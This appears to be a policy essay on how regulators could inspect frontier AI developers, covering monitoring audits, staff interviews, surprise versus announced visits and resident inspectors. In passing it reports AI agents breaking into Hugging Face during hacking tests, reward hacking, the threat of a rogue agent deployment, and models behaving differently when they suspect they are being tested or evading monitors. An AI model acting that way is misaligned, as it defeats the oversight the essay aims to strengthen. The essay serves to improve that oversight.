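Documents are good evidence of what a company decided, when, and on what grounds. Inspectors can also use them to decide where to start. For example, Anthropic has written that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring, and an inspector who had read that would examine those stages first. But people write documents with readers in mind, and practice changes afterwards. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that a reviewer who sees only organisation charts, board minutes and published statements cannot tell whether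 behaviour still matches them.

A true figure in a document can also mislead. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on some of the most dangerous work, the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Inspectors can catch such gaps by comparing the figure with the logs or by asking an engineer what it leaves out.

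### One visit from arrival to report

In a hypothetical inspection, four officials arrive one morning to check a developer's claim to its regulator that it monitors every internal agent. They show their authorisation at reception and ask the company to stop automatically deleting logs for the time being. The company gives them a lockable room and read-only accounts, as banks must do for inspectors from the European Central Bank.

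Inspectors first have to make the claim testable, because "agent" and "monitored" could each mean several things. They define "agent" broadly, as any run in which a model can execute commands. They count a run as monitored if a program has checked the whole transcript within a day and a suitable reviewer has dealt with any alert. They can then check whether the monitoring record exists, whether the alert works and whether anybody responds to it.

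For the first check, inspectors draw a random sample of runs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, and look for a matching monitoring record for each one. They don't sample from the monitoring system's own records, because those contain only runs that were monitored.

The sample has to be fairly large. If a share *p* of all runs is unmonitored, a random sample of *n* runs will contain at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one, while a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. The officials take 3,000 runs from the past month and find 40 without a monitoring record. Of these, 31 come from a cluster that the company uses for hacking tests, and 9 are subagents. (These kinds of gaps really existed at OpenAI and Anthropic.) Since gaps are concentrated like this, it would also be sensible to take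 an extra sample from each of the riskiest kinds of work.

Next they ask an engineer to demonstrate the system. The engineer starts a harmless agent and tells it to try to open a file it has no permission to read. An alert appears within two minutes. The officials then follow the alert through each later stage and note who is responsible for that stage, a technique auditors call a walkthrough. They find that a filter, added to reduce false alarms, discarded the alert before any reviewer could see it. The engineer did not know the filter did this. Charnock and colleagues describe this kind of failure, in which a monitor detects harmful behaviour and a later stage discards the finding. When the engineer repeats the demonstration on the hacking-test cluster, no alert appears.

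Finally, the inspectors compare the written policy with practice. The January policy requires monitoring for all agents, without exceptions, but a configuration file exempts hacking tests. An engineer added the exemption in April because those tests constantly set off alerts. In a private interview, the engineer says a manager approved the exemption in a chat message. The head of security has never heard of the exemption. The inspectors copy the file and the message.

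The officials can then report that the claim is false, by how much, and why. About 1.3% of the sampled runs had no monitoring record, and the share for the whole month is probably between 1% and 2%. Most of the unmonitored runs were hacking tests, under an exemption that nobody had written into the policy. At least some alerts never reached a reviewer. The officials should also state what they did not establish, including how often the monitor misclassifies the transcripts it reads and whether the company has chips that the scheduler does not list. After the company fixes the faults, the officials repeat the demonstration.

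The officials needed all three channels. The policy alone would have confirmed the company's claim, and so would the engineer, who believed that alerts reached a reviewer. The logs alone would have shown the 40 runs but not the reason for them.

Inspectors would still miss much on a visit like this. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance and estimates what an auditor could detect at each.

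| Level | Access | Could detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks; mainly the model's interface and a few documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; samples of logs, incident records, interviews across teams | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled systems; undisclosed training runs |
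| 3 | Years; any system and any relevant employee | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

In the imagined visit, inspectors would use roughly the methods of level 2 to check one claim. They would catch carelessness but probably not a company that had set out to deceive them.

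### What staff know and whether they will say it

Some important facts about a safeguard aren't written down, such as which alerts everyone ignores and which rules people waive before a deadline, but engineers know them. If an official had gone from team to team at OpenAI in June and asked what had surprised people lately, the official would have had a fair chance of hearing about the agents' message board.

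*AI Emergency Preparedness (2024)* proposed that US government officials interview researchers at the top three to five developers at regular intervals, for instance monthly, because researchers are often the first to notice a new ability or an early sign of danger. Interviews can also draw out forecasts, which logs don't contain. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether they expect current methods of controlling models to remain reliable in three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready.

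Whether to interview people together or alone depends on the question. Groups are better at reconstructing a procedure, because colleagues correct one another and fill in forgotten steps. Individual interviews are better for finding out whether anyone has ignored a warning. Homewood and colleagues cite a study which found that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share in the reward, and they worry that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Much of a frontier developer's staff owns shares in it and would benefit from a rise in its value.

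Private interviews avoid this only if management cannot work out who said what. If officials interview two people and then report a skipped test, the source is obvious. Interviewing all fifteen members of a team for an hour each makes the source much harder to identify. This takes more time but is probably worth it whenever the subject is misconduct.

Companies will often want their own lawyer in the room. A lawyer can usefully keep the conversation within the scope of the inspection and tell an employee what a confidentiality agreement permits. But the lawyer works for the company, so the employee has to assume that management will hear every word. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers a similar problem in international inspections and suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. An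 observer can be useful in company inspections too, but it should be someone the interviewee has no reason to fear. A reasonable rule would let the company's lawyer attend when managers speak for the company, and let other employees come alone or bring their own adviser. The right to silence and legal privilege would still limit what officials could insist on.

Even in private, employees hold back information. Homewood and colleagues sort the causes into three groups. First, some employees fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Second, some want to protect their pay, or work in a culture where people do not discuss problems with outsiders. Third, some worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or creating evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing. The proposed remedies include anonymous surveys, interviews that staff can trust to be private,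 and a clear explanation from management of what staff may disclose.

These remedies depend on the company having invited the reviewers in and wanting the review to work. Government interviews would be easier because a statute can override a confidentiality agreement, but harder because employees know that an official can punish the company.

Staff might also lie. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates interviews as simple and well precedented but of unclear effectiveness, since they fail if accomplices can lie undetected. Inspectors usually guard against this by asking people the same questions separately and comparing their answers with one another and with the logs. Lie detectors would not add much at present. Scher lists them as a possible tool but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker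 and colleagues, however, are thinking of states that are determined to cheat. A cover-up inside a company would often need dozens of people to keep to one story, and the company would lack a state's means of frightening them.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Regular interviews give employees a safer way to raise concerns than contacting a regulator themselves, for which they may lose their jobs. An employee who answers an official's questions is only doing what everyone else on the team did that day. Wasil and colleagues recommend interviews partly for this reason, since a determined violator might otherwise stop its staff from reaching the authorities.

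Interviewing staff works only if the law protects them from retaliation for what they say. Without that protection, they would have good reason to withhold information from inspectors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* observes that existing whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. This gap matters because private companies build most of the models. The EU's AI Act has explicit provisions on whistleblowing.

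Paying whistleblowers may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the sanctions it collects, and Scher puts the total since 2010 at more than $2 billion. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion a day of customers' funds. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million. Payments this large require large fines, and the penalties in current AI laws are mostly far smaller. Under the same formula, California's maximum penalty would yield at most $300,000 per violation, which is not much compensation for a senior researcher risking a career.

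Interviews and whistleblowing require no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* concludes that both are likely to be critical if governments need to verify anything in the near future, because many of the more technical methods are not ready.

### What METR learned from four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the nearest thing to an industry-wide trial of these methods. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. Much of the information came from all four companies' answers to a detailed questionnaire, written by METR, about their models' abilities, internal use of AI and monitoring.

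The answers contained facts that the companies had not published, and they made it possible to compare developers. METR found, for example, that developers differ in how thoroughly they track internal use of computing power. This matters because an agent that can take computing power without being noticed can keep running undetected. According to Wiblin, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, Google DeepMind planned to introduce a similar rule, and Meta had no such protection as far as was publicly known.

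METR also spoke to staff, and one Anthropic employee said that the main defence against reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task, was to make the training environments harder to exploit. An inspector could follow that up in the documents, where Anthropic acknowledges that its reviews did not catch every problematic environment before training. Together, the interview and the documents show that the company relies heavily on a defence that has gaps.

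METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide one for long from a serious investigation. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a badly misaligned model within days, or at most weeks.

Companies answering the questionnaire could not report faults they did not know about. Rein's attacks on the system exposed bugs in Anthropic's monitoring, and Rein suspected that another 5 to 20 basic ones remained. Anthropic was the only one of the four companies to host such a test, so outsiders do not know whether the other three had similar gaps. OpenAI also answered the questionnaire, and two months later its agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that its reasoning monitors did not cover. A questionnaire would have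 exposed that lack of coverage only if someone had asked specifically about hacking tests and the person answering had known of the gap. This suggests that inspectors should use questionnaires to decide what to examine, then look for faults with hands-on tests.

### Is there anything to see in a building?

On one view, an official would learn no more by visiting an AI developer's office than by examining its data remotely, because the visit would show only people typing on laptops. A chemical plant, by contrast, has tanks, pipes and residues that an inspector can measure.

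Scher acknowledges that chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. About half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight high-end chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Much of a chemical plant inspection is also paperwork, so the contrast with AI developers is weaker than it looks. International chemical weapons inspectors tour the site, agree a plan, make physical checks and then go through the facility's records. AI research leaves records too, because the work is difficult and researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments.

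At a data centre, inspectors can count the chips, compare their identifiers with the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* classes such inspections as feasible today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It is much harder to check what a chip has been computing, because inspectors would need reliable activity logs and a dishonest operator could falsify them.

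Inspectors would visit an office mainly to get access. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders could in theory do much of this work remotely, with the same permissions as a remote employee. But the company would then have to either expose sensitive systems over the internet, where a stolen password could let an attacker in, or build a copy for the inspectors, which might not match the original. On site, inspectors can use the company's own machines under supervision. They can also ask an engineer a follow-up question in person, which is easier than sending another written request and waiting. These advantages are real but limited, because a regulator with deep remote access and a right to interview staff by video would have most of what a visit offers.

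The objection is strongest when a company is hiding something. The company could conceal code or move a project to an organisation unknown to the regulator, and officials visiting its headquarters would find nothing wrong. Visits are better suited to a known company that mostly obeys the law and is sometimes careless, as the developers in the 2026 incidents seem to have been.

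## Whether surprise makes inspections work better

A careless company that knows when an inspector is coming can fix its faults before the visit. Supporters of unannounced inspections usually argue that surprise improves both detection and deterrence. They say that officials who arrive without warning see ordinary conditions and so find more faults, and that a company that could be inspected on any day keeps its practices in order between visits.

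Surprise visits might expose many faults without changing any company's behavior, because the visits are too rare or the penalties too small. The prospect of a visit might also keep companies so careful that officials find almost nothing when they arrive. A short list of faults could therefore mean either that deterrence is working or that the inspectors missed things.

### A small model of deterrence

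Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison of costs, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 paper on crime and punishment. Let *c* be the monthly cost of complying with a rule, *p* the chance of a visit in any month, *q* the chance that a visit finds the fault, and *F* the penalty. A company that cares only about money complies when

*p* × *q* × *F* > *c*

Suppose monitoring every internal agent costs a developer $2 million a month, mostly in slower research. Suppose also that officials visit at random about once a year, a one-in-twelve chance in any month, and always find a lapse when they visit. The penalty must then exceed $24 million to deter the developer from skipping the monitoring. If officials find the lapse only half the time, the penalty must exceed $48 million. If they visit about once a quarter and always find it, any penalty over $6 million is enough.

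Under the same odds, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would justify spending only about $83,000 a month on compliance. Counting each month as a separate violation would not help much, because even if inspectors could prove every month's lapse from the logs, the company would pay $1 million for each month in which it had saved $2 million. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of turnover exceeds $24 million once turnover exceeds $800 million. So in this example the EU's maximum could deter a large developer but California's could not, though a regulator might not impose the maximum for a first lapse.

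Suppose the developer learns the date of the visit a month ahead. It complies for that month, which costs $2 million, and saves $22 million over the other eleven. Inspectors find nothing, so *q* is zero and no penalty, however large, would make the developer comply all year. I think this is the best theoretical argument for surprise, but it applies only to faults that a company can fix before the visit and that leave no trace. If reliable logs show what happened in the other eleven months, an announced inspection can still find the lapse.

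The model leaves out companies' concerns about their reputation, accidents and orders to stop a project, any of which could matter more than a fine. It also assumes that the company knows it is breaking the rule. Nobody with authority had noticed many of the failures of 2026, and a penalty can prevent such failures only by giving companies a reason to look for them. For these failures, detection probably matters more than deterrence.

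### Restaurants, food plants and air monitors

The clearest evidence on detection comes from restaurants. In Las Vegas, a health inspector may check several restaurants in the same casino or shopping mall on one trip. The first restaurant gets no warning, while the others have time to hear that an inspector is in the building. Makofske (2021), in *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises*, compared each restaurant's results when it came first with its results when it came later. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21% more penalty points and cited it for 31% more critical violations, those directly related to illness or injury from food.

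The later restaurants had only about 84 minutes' warning on average. In that time a manager can remind staff to wash their hands, but can't replace the plumbing or get rid of pests. The results in the working paper, which covers 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants, are what one would expect if warning were the cause. Being inspected first raised the number of procedural lapses by about 26%, but raised the number of faults that nobody could fix that day by only about 5%. Makofske also checked whether inspectors were getting tired or were starting with the restaurants they suspected, and neither explained the result.

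That study could not test deterrence, but *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) examines both detection and deterrence, using a change of procedure in Arizona. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call, which it had to schedule in advance. Most other food businesses continued to get surprise visits in person. The study compares about 600 establishments that switched to video with more than 13,000 that did not.

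Video inspections could miss some faults even without advance notice. To separate this from the effect of notice, Makofske first tracked five violations that staff had to test for on camera, using a thermometer or chemical test strips. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these on video, and the drop reversed completely when surprise visits returned. The kitchens had apparently corrected the faults just before the call. Counts of all violations fell by 41% on video. At the first surprise visit afterwards, they were 28% higher than before the switch to video, which suggests that kitchens had let their standards slip while all their inspections were announced. This is the best evidence for deterrence among these studies. Kitchens may also have relaxed because a camera shows less than a visitor sees, so the result doesn't completely isolate the effect of surprise.

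Food plants in Finland show a similar gap. According to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, plants got the top grade in 50.6% of announced inspections and 37.8% of unannounced ones. Some of the largest differences were in things that are easy to fix, such as displaying the last inspection report and wearing proper work clothes. Dairies, however, did slightly better in unannounced inspections. These figures are weaker evidence than the American ones because inspections were not randomly assigned to be announced or unannounced, and inspectors may have chosen unannounced visits for the plants they trusted least.

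Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied an entirely predictable check. Many American air monitors measure particle pollution only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates before the year begins. Zou used 13 years of satellite data to compare pollution on monitoring days with pollution on other days. Near these monitors, pollution was 1.6% lower on monitoring days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when the same county's air had been good. There was no gap at sites that measured every day. On monitoring days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less.

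An average gap of 1.6% is small, but supervisors of AI developers should care more about the 7%, because the schedule distorted behaviour most when a county had the most to lose, which is also when a regulator most needs an accurate reading. Measuring every day would solve the problem, but the agency estimated in 1993 that this would cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day.

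### Hospitals and nursing homes

Surprise made little difference in the only large randomised trial. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and had reason to expect the inspection in the two days before it, but the inspectors arrived about three months early at the hospitals in the unannounced group.

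Teams of one doctor and one nurse rated each hospital on 113 indicators, producing 16,202 ratings. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of ratings from surprise inspections and 96.5% of ratings from announced ones. After adjustment, the rate was 0.6 percentage points lower in surprise inspections, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. Ehlers and colleagues concluded that unannounced inspections were no more effective at detecting problems than announced ones.

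I would not take this trial as strong evidence against surprise inspections at AI developers, mainly because its results had no consequences. The organisers had agreed not to publish them or let them affect a hospital's accreditation, so hospitals that knew the date had no formal reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have chosen to do nothing, in which case the trial compared two groups of hospitals that had not prepared.

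The other reason is that the hospitals did so well that surprise had little to reveal. Ehlers and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise in failures from 5% to 10%, and the interval rules out a rise that large. But a 31% increase in failures, like the one for critical violations in Las Vegas, would have added only about 1.1 percentage points to the 3.5% failure rate, which is well inside the interval. The trial is therefore consistent both with no effect and with a relative effect as large as the one in restaurants.

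Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, found only three relevant earlier articles. They then had Dutch nursing homes inspected twice, first without notice and later with it. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care residents actually received. Announced visits were better for judging how the home was organised. The comparison is hard to interpret because the unannounced visit always came first. By the second visit, the home had had time to fix the problems found in the first, and inspectors may have known where to look.

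The Dutch result still suggests using announced visits to understand a developer's chain of responsibility, since an appointment helps get the right managers and documents in the room, and unannounced visits to see whether anyone reads the alerts on an ordinary day. Neither study found surprise visits especially burdensome, and Klerks and colleagues found some evidence that they reduced the burden of regulation, presumably because nobody spent weeks preparing.

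### What other inspection studies can and cannot show

Some of the best-known research compares more inspection with less, rather than unannounced inspections with announced ones, so it doesn't show whether surprise matters. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that they had not. Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims by 26%, with no detectable loss of sales or jobs. This supports inspection in general. The researchers matched workplaces to build the comparison group because they did not have the list from which the inspectors had drawn. A review by the US Department of Labor rates the study's causal evidence as moderate.

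Choosing sites at random is also different from arriving unannounced, and it can waste inspections. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers worked with the pollution regulator on a trial with 960 plants. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 plants were to get at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. This more than doubled the number of inspections, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that compliance rose only slightly. The additional random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues estimate, from a model fitted to the data, that targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

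There are so few frontier AI companies that a regulator could visit all of them often, but it would still have to choose what to inspect at each one. The Gujarat result suggests basing most of those choices on incident reports, complaints and odd figures, and making a smaller share at random to cover systems that nobody suspects.

*Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* offers weak evidence on deterrence. It reports that after Hurricane Ian, residents of Florida nursing homes were more likely to be hospitalized if their home's safety inspection was overdue. Whether an inspected home had passed made no measurable difference. Homes may stay better prepared when they expect a visit, or inspectors may give useful advice. Homes with overdue inspections may also have differed in some other way.

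The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has inspected drug factories for decades without settling whether surprise makes inspections work better. It almost never warns American factories of an inspection, but it has given foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Inspectors still found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, according to the agency's announcement, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*. Announced inspections can therefore find many problems, but the comparison doesn't show how many more unannounced ones would have found, because the foreign factories may have been worse. The FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022, according to GAO, and was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to Pharma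 Manufacturing.

The FDA's experience is more useful on practical questions. Its investigators have relied on translators provided by the factory they were inspecting, and the agency now wants them to refuse hotels and transport arranged by the industry. An inspector who needs an AI developer's engineer to write every database query is in much the same position as an investigator who relies on the factory's translator.

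### Short notice in arms control

States have tried to provide for surprise inspections in treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory. But the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country and may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so access can take five days. To make up for the delay, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave.

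No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), which draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, observes that challenge inspections tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator. A government that requests one is making a public accusation, which may harm its other interests. For a future AI treaty, the paper proposes that unusual patterns in the use of computing power trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. It favors relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backstop.

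We can't tell from this record whether short-notice inspections deter violations. Nobody has exercised the right to demand one, and its existence may have led some states to comply out of fear, or none. The record does show that the power to inspect at short notice is of little use if using it is politically difficult. A national regulator can inspect without a complaint from another government, but its officials might similarly hesitate to make a surprise visit to a company with friends in government, since the visit would look like an accusation. If the law requires some visits at random and others after every serious incident, a visit looks less like an accusation, and the official who orders it has less to explain.

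### What a developer could tidy in a week

Nobody has run a trial of surprise inspections at an AI developer. But the Las Vegas distinction between faults that a manager can fix within hours and faults in the building applies quite well there. The table below applies it to the evidence that inspectors would want, based on a judgment about how such companies work rather than a finding.

| Evidence | What the company could do in a week | What would probably remain |
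|---|---|---|
| A setting that exempts some agents from monitoring | Remove the exemption | The dated change in the code's version history |
| A backlog of unread alerts | Assign people to clear it | The times at which they closed each alert |
| Risky tests in progress | Pause them until the officials leave | Records of past jobs in the scheduler |
| Staff who know of a problem | Coach them, or send them on leave | The memories of the rest of the team |
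| Logs from past months | Delete or edit them, which may be a crime | Gaps, and copies in other systems |
| A large training run | Pause it or describe it misleadingly | Weeks of records of chip and electricity use |
| A safeguard that the company never built | Very little | Its absence |

AI developers can change a lot in a week. Anthropic fixed a problem with its monitoring in one day, and OpenAI promptly wiped compromised machines. Both responses were reasonable, and neither company was preparing for an inspection, but they show how quickly a system can change, for good reasons or bad. A developer could also use its own AI agents to tidy up before an inspection.

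Most of the entries in the right-hand column are records. Surprise therefore matters a great deal if officials examine only conditions on the day of the visit, but much less if they can trust the company's records of earlier periods. A regulator could give a week's notice of a visit and then examine the month before the notice. The company would have to preserve its logs as soon as it received the notice. Officials could also announce the date but choose the systems, sample and interviewees on the morning they arrive, so the company would not know in advance what to prepare.

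These substitutes fail where records are missing or unreliable, as they partly were in the Hugging Face case. Some lapses leave no record, such as a reviewer approving every alert without reading it. In such cases, inspectors have no good substitute for observing an ordinary day's work.

### The cost of secure access without notice

Unannounced inspections are harder to carry out at a frontier developer than at a restaurant, because the developer's security staff should turn away a stranger who asks for access to its most sensitive systems. Charnock and colleagues list four options for timing embedded assessments: unannounced, at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, or after particular events. They prefer continuous assessment, which would make surprise largely irrelevant. They also recommend agreeing in advance on access rights, security rules and legal protections.

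A regulator that wants surprise could do most of this work beforehand too. It could vet a pool of inspectors, settle what they may copy and remove, and have the company prepare a secure room and read-only accounts that stay switched off until needed. The company would then know that an inspection was possible but not when it would happen. These preparations cost money even in a year without inspections, because staff change, and accounts and training go out of date. Dormant accounts with wide access are also a tempting target for hackers, so the company would have to guard them like its other sensitive credentials.

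Preparation also limits the warning the company gets on the day. If security staff take three hours to verify the officials and activate their accounts, the company has had more than twice the warning that mattered in Las Vegas. Officials should therefore ask the company to freeze deletions and changes to monitoring as soon as they arrive, before any paperwork. The company would need an exception for urgent security fixes, with a record of each one.

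A surprise visit to one frontier developer could also alert the others within hours, because there are only a handful of them and many of their employees know one another. Makofske suggests that health departments send teams to inspect several restaurants in a building at once. An AI regulator could similarly visit several developers on the same morning, though it would be hard to get enough qualified people to do so.

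Unannounced visits can also go wrong for practical reasons. The one engineer who understands the monitoring system may be on holiday, or the company may be in the middle of a real emergency. The Danish inspectors reported no problems in finding the people or data they needed, but a hospital has staff on duty at all hours and someone is always responsible for each ward. A developer could come close to this by naming a deputy for each critical system, which it should probably do even without inspections.

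### Surprising the company without surprising the model

Inspectors want to examine the conduct of the model as well as the company, and arriving unannounced may do nothing to help them assess the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that recent models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test may not need advance warning, because it can guess from the task itself, for instance when a file it has been told not to open is too obviously a trap.

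A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in ordinary work, because it thinks nothing is at stake. Anthropic's models may have done this when they discounted signs that their targets were real. A staged demonstration may therefore misrepresent a model's ordinary behavior, and an inspector can't assume in which direction.

This affects some parts of an inspection much more than others. Officials can test whether a monitor covers a particular cluster regardless of what the agent believes, as long as it carries out the action that should set off the alert. The agent's beliefs matter a great deal when officials want to know whether it would try to evade the monitor without being told to. Transcripts of ordinary work from before the visit are better evidence of that than a new test, because neither the company nor the model was adjusting its behavior for the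 inspectors at the time.

Even those transcripts are not perfectly natural, since a model that often suspects a test may also suspect one during ordinary work. That suspicion could help for a while, because a model that can't tell when it is being checked has a reason to behave well all the time, as a restaurant does under random visits. But the effect would last only as long as the model couldn't tell tests from ordinary work, and developers can't count on that as models improve.

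## Permanent presence: resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

A regulator that keeps staff inside a company all year does not have to choose when to visit. Nuclear and banking regulators have worked this way for decades, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work alongside their own staff. Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators both have a desk and much the same access as an employee, so the two arrangements can look alike from day to day. But a resident inspector is a government official with a legal right to be there, while an embedded evaluator works for an independent organisation that the company has agreed to host.

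| | Resident inspector | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the person | The regulator | The developer and the evaluator's organisation, by agreement |
| Who pays | The government, which often recovers the cost through fees on the industry | The evaluator's donors, or the developer |
| Can the company end it? | Only by giving up the regulated activity | Yes, within the terms of the contract |
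| Who gets the findings | The regulator, which can act on them | The developer first, then the public, minus redactions |

Intermediate forms are possible. For example, a law could require every frontier developer to host a private evaluator chosen by a public body. That evaluator would have much of a resident inspector's independence.

### Nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. They walk the site, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and sit in on meetings, and the commission sends specialist teams when a job needs more expertise. Federal rules require the plant to give residents free office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee. The rules also forbid staff to tell one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Residents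 report to the commission, which grades each finding by its importance for safety and increases inspections at a plant as its grades get worse.

Resident inspectors can still miss a serious fault. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while residents worked at the plant. GAO, the congressional auditor, later found that inspectors had known of several signs of the leak but had not recognised what they meant.

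The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners continuously on site at the largest American banks, those with more than $500 billion in assets. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight most important bank groups. British supervisors also follow individual banks closely but mostly don't work inside them, since they can examine a bank's data and question its managers from elsewhere. AI developers resemble banks more than nuclear plants in this respect. Resident inspectors may therefore be useful because the same people study one company for years, and being on site may matter mainly when the evidence is too sensitive to leave the building.

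American slaughterhouses have the strictest form of permanent presence. No plant may slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, and inspectors examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards. If the inspector leaves, production stops without anyone first having to win a dispute over enforcement. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a rule that a developer may run its most dangerous tests, such as hacking exercises with models without safeguards, only while an official is on duty. That would be expensive and would slow testing, but an outsider would have been present for most of the 2026 break-ins.

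### What bank supervision achieves

Banking is a hard test for permanent presence, because bank supervisors have about as much access as any regulator and banks still fail.

Research mostly finds that closer supervision reduces risk. Each of the Federal Reserve's regional banks gives extra attention to the largest banks in its own district, so two banks of similar size can receive different amounts of attention if they are in different districts. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used this difference to compare similar banks. The more closely supervised banks held less risky loans and were less volatile, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

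*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies an accidental cut in supervision. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and some neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners did not move with it. The associations it supervised then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and their failures cost more. Distance from supervisors also seems to matter. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) reports that after regulators closed local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and became more likely to fail.

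These studies compare more supervision with less, or nearer supervisors with more distant ones, so none of them isolates the effect of stationing supervisors inside a bank. But they make it hard to argue that attentive supervision achieves nothing, and the first study is evidence against the claim that it must slow an industry down.

The main evidence on the other side is the failure of Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve published a review the following month, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The reviewers first blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. They also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about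 three times the average for comparable banks. Supervisors were planning to downgrade its rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they had finished. Staff told the reviewers they had been under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion.

The bank supervisors had access and had documented many of the problems, but they were too slow to act on them. This suggests that putting knowledgeable people inside AI developers would not be enough, especially since developers change their systems faster than banks change their balance sheets. It also suggests that a finding about a frontier developer should come with a deadline for the fix, and that someone should have the authority to stop the activity if the developer misses it.

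### The first evaluators inside AI developers

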